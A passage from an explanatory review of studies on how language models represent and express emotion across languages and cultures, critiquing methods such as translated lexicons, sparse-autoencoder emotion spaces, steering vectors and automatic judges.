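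The researchers acknowledge that the separate models differ in training data as well as language. Two English models trained on different data might also have a correlation well below 1. Every comparison between languages involves English. If Spanish and Chinese also moved closer to each other in XLM-R, the cause could be a language-neutral space rather than a shift toward English. The same ambiguity complicates the debate over whether models work through English.

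The researchers also tested whether the vectors reflect a known cultural difference. Psychologists have found that pride is more accepted, and shame less accepted, in the United States than in Japan. As expected, the vectors for English pride had a slightly higher valence than those for Japanese pride, and the vectors for English shame had a slightly lower valence than those for Japanese shame. But English pride did not have the higher arousal that the researchers had predicted, and they call the result inconclusive.

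GPT-3 showed no consistent difference between English and Japanese in how likely it was to follow a scenario, such as receiving an award in front of colleagues, with pride or shame. However, the researchers compared the total probability of an English sentence with that of its Japanese translation, and total probability also depends on how many tokens each sentence has. A better test would compare "proud" with "ashamed" within each language before comparing the languages.

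Finally, Havaldar and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how they would feel in 19 situations, such as when guests keep their shoes on indoors. They asked either in English, adding a sentence such as "You live in Japan", or in the local language without that sentence. Eight volunteers, two per language, rated how well the answers fitted what a native speaker would say. Answers in Chinese and Japanese got lower ratings than English answers to prompts that named China or Japan. The researchers compare GPT-4 in Japanese to an American who speaks Japanese fluently but does not know the culture.

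Besides having few raters, the study used a single score for both natural wording and appropriate emotion, so an awkward phrase could look like a cultural error. A mistranslated question could also look like one. When asked in Japanese about confronting a friend at the friend's home, GPT-4 answered that it would be fun and exciting. But the question used *taiketsu suru*, which often means facing an opponent in a contest, so GPT-4 may have been talking about a game.

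### Newer models

Later work has found similar problems in newer models, but English norms do not explain all of them. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, with 598 European American and Latin American participants in an earlier survey. European Americans expressed emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger, more strongly than emotions that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt, while Latin Americans did the opposite.

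When the researchers told the models to answer as members of each group, all six favoured the connecting emotions for both. The models were therefore wrong about European Americans, who are well represented in English training data. One possible reason is that developers train chat models to sound friendly, which could push the answers towards connecting emotions whatever the culture.

The models also reproduced human patterns better when the questions for Latin American personas were in English rather than Spanish. The researchers gave each model a point for every human pattern it reproduced and subtracted one for every pattern it reversed. Across eight patterns, the average score was 2.3 in Spanish and 4.7 in English. As with GPT-4 in Japanese, the models seemed to have learned more about the culture than their answers in its language showed.

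Dai and colleagues tested 17 models on everyday scenarios in seven languages. They translated the scenarios from English and had native speakers of each language choose one of 14 emotions. On text alone, the best model's average accuracy was 47%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62% in English but 30% in Japanese. On scenarios with images, Gemma 3 27B matched the Japanese speakers' labels 30% of the time with Japanese prompts and 44% with English ones.

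These scores come from unusually difficult scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios for which three models' predictions varied between languages. Two of those three models were also among the models they tested. The scores therefore do not measure how often models misjudge emotion in ordinary text. They also measure only the models' answers, and a model could represent a cultural difference internally without using it when it answers.

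### Human ratings in English and Chinese

*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* studied Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B with sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of 26 emotions, it took up to ten closely associated words from word-association experiments that other researchers had run separately in English and Chinese. Every feature that a language's words activated became part of that language's emotion space.

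The researchers then trained regression models to predict human ratings of valence and arousal from the features. They had ratings for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. In the main test, they compared the predictions for each language with human ratings in that language, not with a common standard. In a second test, they trained the models on one language's ratings and predicted the other's.

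Predictions were more accurate for valence than for arousal, and less accurate between languages than within one. The features common to both emotion spaces worked about as well as the full set. The study plots the correlations without giving their values. All of them were statistically significant, but the threshold for significance was a correlation of at most 0.01, so significance is almost no evidence of strong agreement.

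The common features also worked better than features outside both emotion spaces, but this comparison is unfair. In one layer of Gemma, the English space contained 8,249 of the 16,384 features, about half. None of the few hundred emotion words activated the features outside both spaces. Many of those features may hardly respond to single words, in which case they could not predict valence or anything else. Features activated by a similar number of neutral words would be a better control. The English and Chinese spaces in this layer had 5,662 features in common, compared with about 4,000 expected by chance.

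Using separate ratings does not rule out English norms either, because English and Chinese speakers probably agree about most words. Suppose their ratings have a correlation of 0.9. A model that knows only the English ratings, and predicts them with a correlation of 0.8, would predict the Chinese ratings with a correlation of about

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

This would look like good agreement with Chinese speakers. A more revealing test would use only words that the two groups rate differently and check which group's ratings the model matches when given Chinese text.

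The evidence that valence and arousal organise the spaces has a similar weakness. The researchers compressed the features into three dimensions with a method that used the emotion labels to pull words with the same label together. Even if the method had placed the 26 groups at random, their positions along a given dimension would typically correlate with valence at about 0.2. With thousands of words, even a much smaller correlation is statistically significant.

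In the steering experiment, researchers prompted both models to write sentences containing each of 400 neutral English words. They added vectors for six emotions and scored the output with a classifier trained on English. In both models, the target emotion's score rose steadily with the strength of the vector. This is good evidence that the features affect expressed emotion in English, but the experiment did not test transfer between languages.

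The paper gives only three Chinese examples, all from Gemma. The table of examples lists the steering vectors as coming from the English emotion space, although the paper elsewhere describes the vectors as language-specific. If the vectors were English, two of the examples suggest that they transferred successfully, making a winning athlete sad and someone watching a horror film excited. In the third, the vector for confusion made the answer negative, but the elderly Nobel laureate described feeling lonely and misunderstood rather than confused.

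The published version, *Decoding and controlling emotion in LLMs through human-aligned representational geometry* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), drops from its title the claim that AI shares emotion with humans. Its abstract describes a shared basis for the meaning of emotion words in English and Chinese, which is closer to what the experiments tested.

### How tests can create agreement

Starting from English limits the differences a test can find. Havaldar and colleagues machine-translated their 271 English emotion words and got only 210 distinct Chinese ones, so at least 61 English distinctions were lost. The list also left out any distinction that Chinese makes but English does not.

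English label sets have a similar effect. If annotators can choose only anger, fear, joy or sadness, they must assign a feeling that falls between two of these to one of them or leave it out. A probe trained on their labels then learns the researchers' categories. The probe may transfer well between two languages even if their speakers would have drawn the boundaries between emotions differently.

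Translating a lexicon without collecting new ratings makes the problem worse. Laurent and colleagues kept the English ratings for their translated word lists, and they warn that the universality they found is "mathematical rather than cultural".

An automatic judge may then apply the same norms when it scores the output. *REGARD* (2026) compared two model judges with human raters on 300 texts about Russian-language topics. For a text about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan, the judges gave an average valence of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human raters gave 0.43. The judges seem to have scored diplomatic wording as positive where people saw ambivalence. The study presents this text as an example of large disagreement, so it may not be typical. Both judges found the same differences between groups. The study treats this as evidence against a cultural bias in one judge, but two models with similar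 training data could share a bias.

### How tests can create disagreement

Mismatched data can make a shared representation look language-specific. Genre and language vary together in most of the text collections that Reichman and colleagues used, and the speech study of emotion neurons had only one collection of recordings per language.

Annotators can have the same effect even when the genre matches. Suppose a model places angry sentences at 1 and sad ones at −1 in two languages. In the second language, annotators follow different guidelines, and 30% of the sentences they label as angry are ones that the first group would call sad. The measured average for anger in that language is then

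0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The averages differ by 0.6, although the model represents both languages identically. The difference is cultural and worth measuring if the annotators disagree because anger has a broader meaning in one of the languages, but it is an error if it comes from the guidelines. It would help separate these causes if bilingual annotators labeled samples from both collections using the same guidelines.

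Bad translations of labels also create false differences. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* translates disgust as *yànfán*, which is closer to being fed up, and entrapment as *xiànjǐng*, which means a trap or pitfall. Any difference between the English and Chinese features for these emotions could come from the choice of words.

As with the speech recordings, comparing two English collections would show how large such errors are. To avoid false agreement, researchers could collect texts written in each language and let native speakers describe the emotions in their own words before anyone translates the labels.

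### What a shared direction could miss

The German word *Sehnsucht* means a strong desire for an alternative life, and Jackson and colleagues cite it as having no direct English translation. The feeling can be painful and pleasant at once, so a valence axis might place a sentence about it near the middle, alongside emotionally neutral text. Annotators choosing from a short list of English labels might call it sadness.

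To see how much this could leave out, imagine that a model represents emotion with three coordinates: valence, arousal and longing for another life. Neutral text is at (0, 0, 0), and a sentence about *Sehnsucht* is at (−1, 1, 3). If the directions that researchers extract from English labels cover only valence and arousal, they capture

(1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 9) ≈ 18%

of the squared distance between this sentence and neutral text. These directions could transfer perfectly between English and German for joy, anger and sadness and still miss most of what makes *Sehnsucht* distinctive.

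A model could represent *Sehnsucht* in English even though English has no single word for it. English writers can describe the feeling in a phrase, and the model might represent that phrase in the same way as the German word. Researchers could test this by finding a direction that separates German sentences about *Sehnsucht* from ones about ordinary desire, then checking whether it also separates English descriptions of the two.

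### Shared valence and different categories

One reply to these cultural objections is that emotions can differ between cultures and still share a valence axis. The data from the 2,474 languages fit this view, since valence and activation organised the emotion concepts in nearly all language families while the finer clusters varied. Languages can also place the same emotion at different points on a shared axis. In a model that did this, shame could be less negative in Japanese than in English, and a steering vector for valence would still work in both.

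The reply defends the claim that languages share valence, but it also limits what high overall similarity can prove. Take three pleasant emotions at 3 on the valence axis and three unpleasant ones at −3 in every language. The variance due to valence is 9. If the finer differences between the emotions have a variance of 1 and are completely different in each language, the invariant share is

9 / (9 + 1) = 90%

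The languages would appear to share nearly everything, yet nothing that separates anger from fear or sadness would be common to them.

Most sentiment experiments cannot detect this, because they compare only positive and negative text. A better test would compare emotions with similar valence and arousal, such as anger and fear, or remove all directions that predict valence and arousal before measuring how much the languages share. The film-review experiment with Qwen3-4B showed that removing a single valence axis is not enough. Researchers could then check whether the remaining differences match those between speakers of those languages, for example whether grief lies closer to regret in Persian and closer to anxiety in Dargwa.
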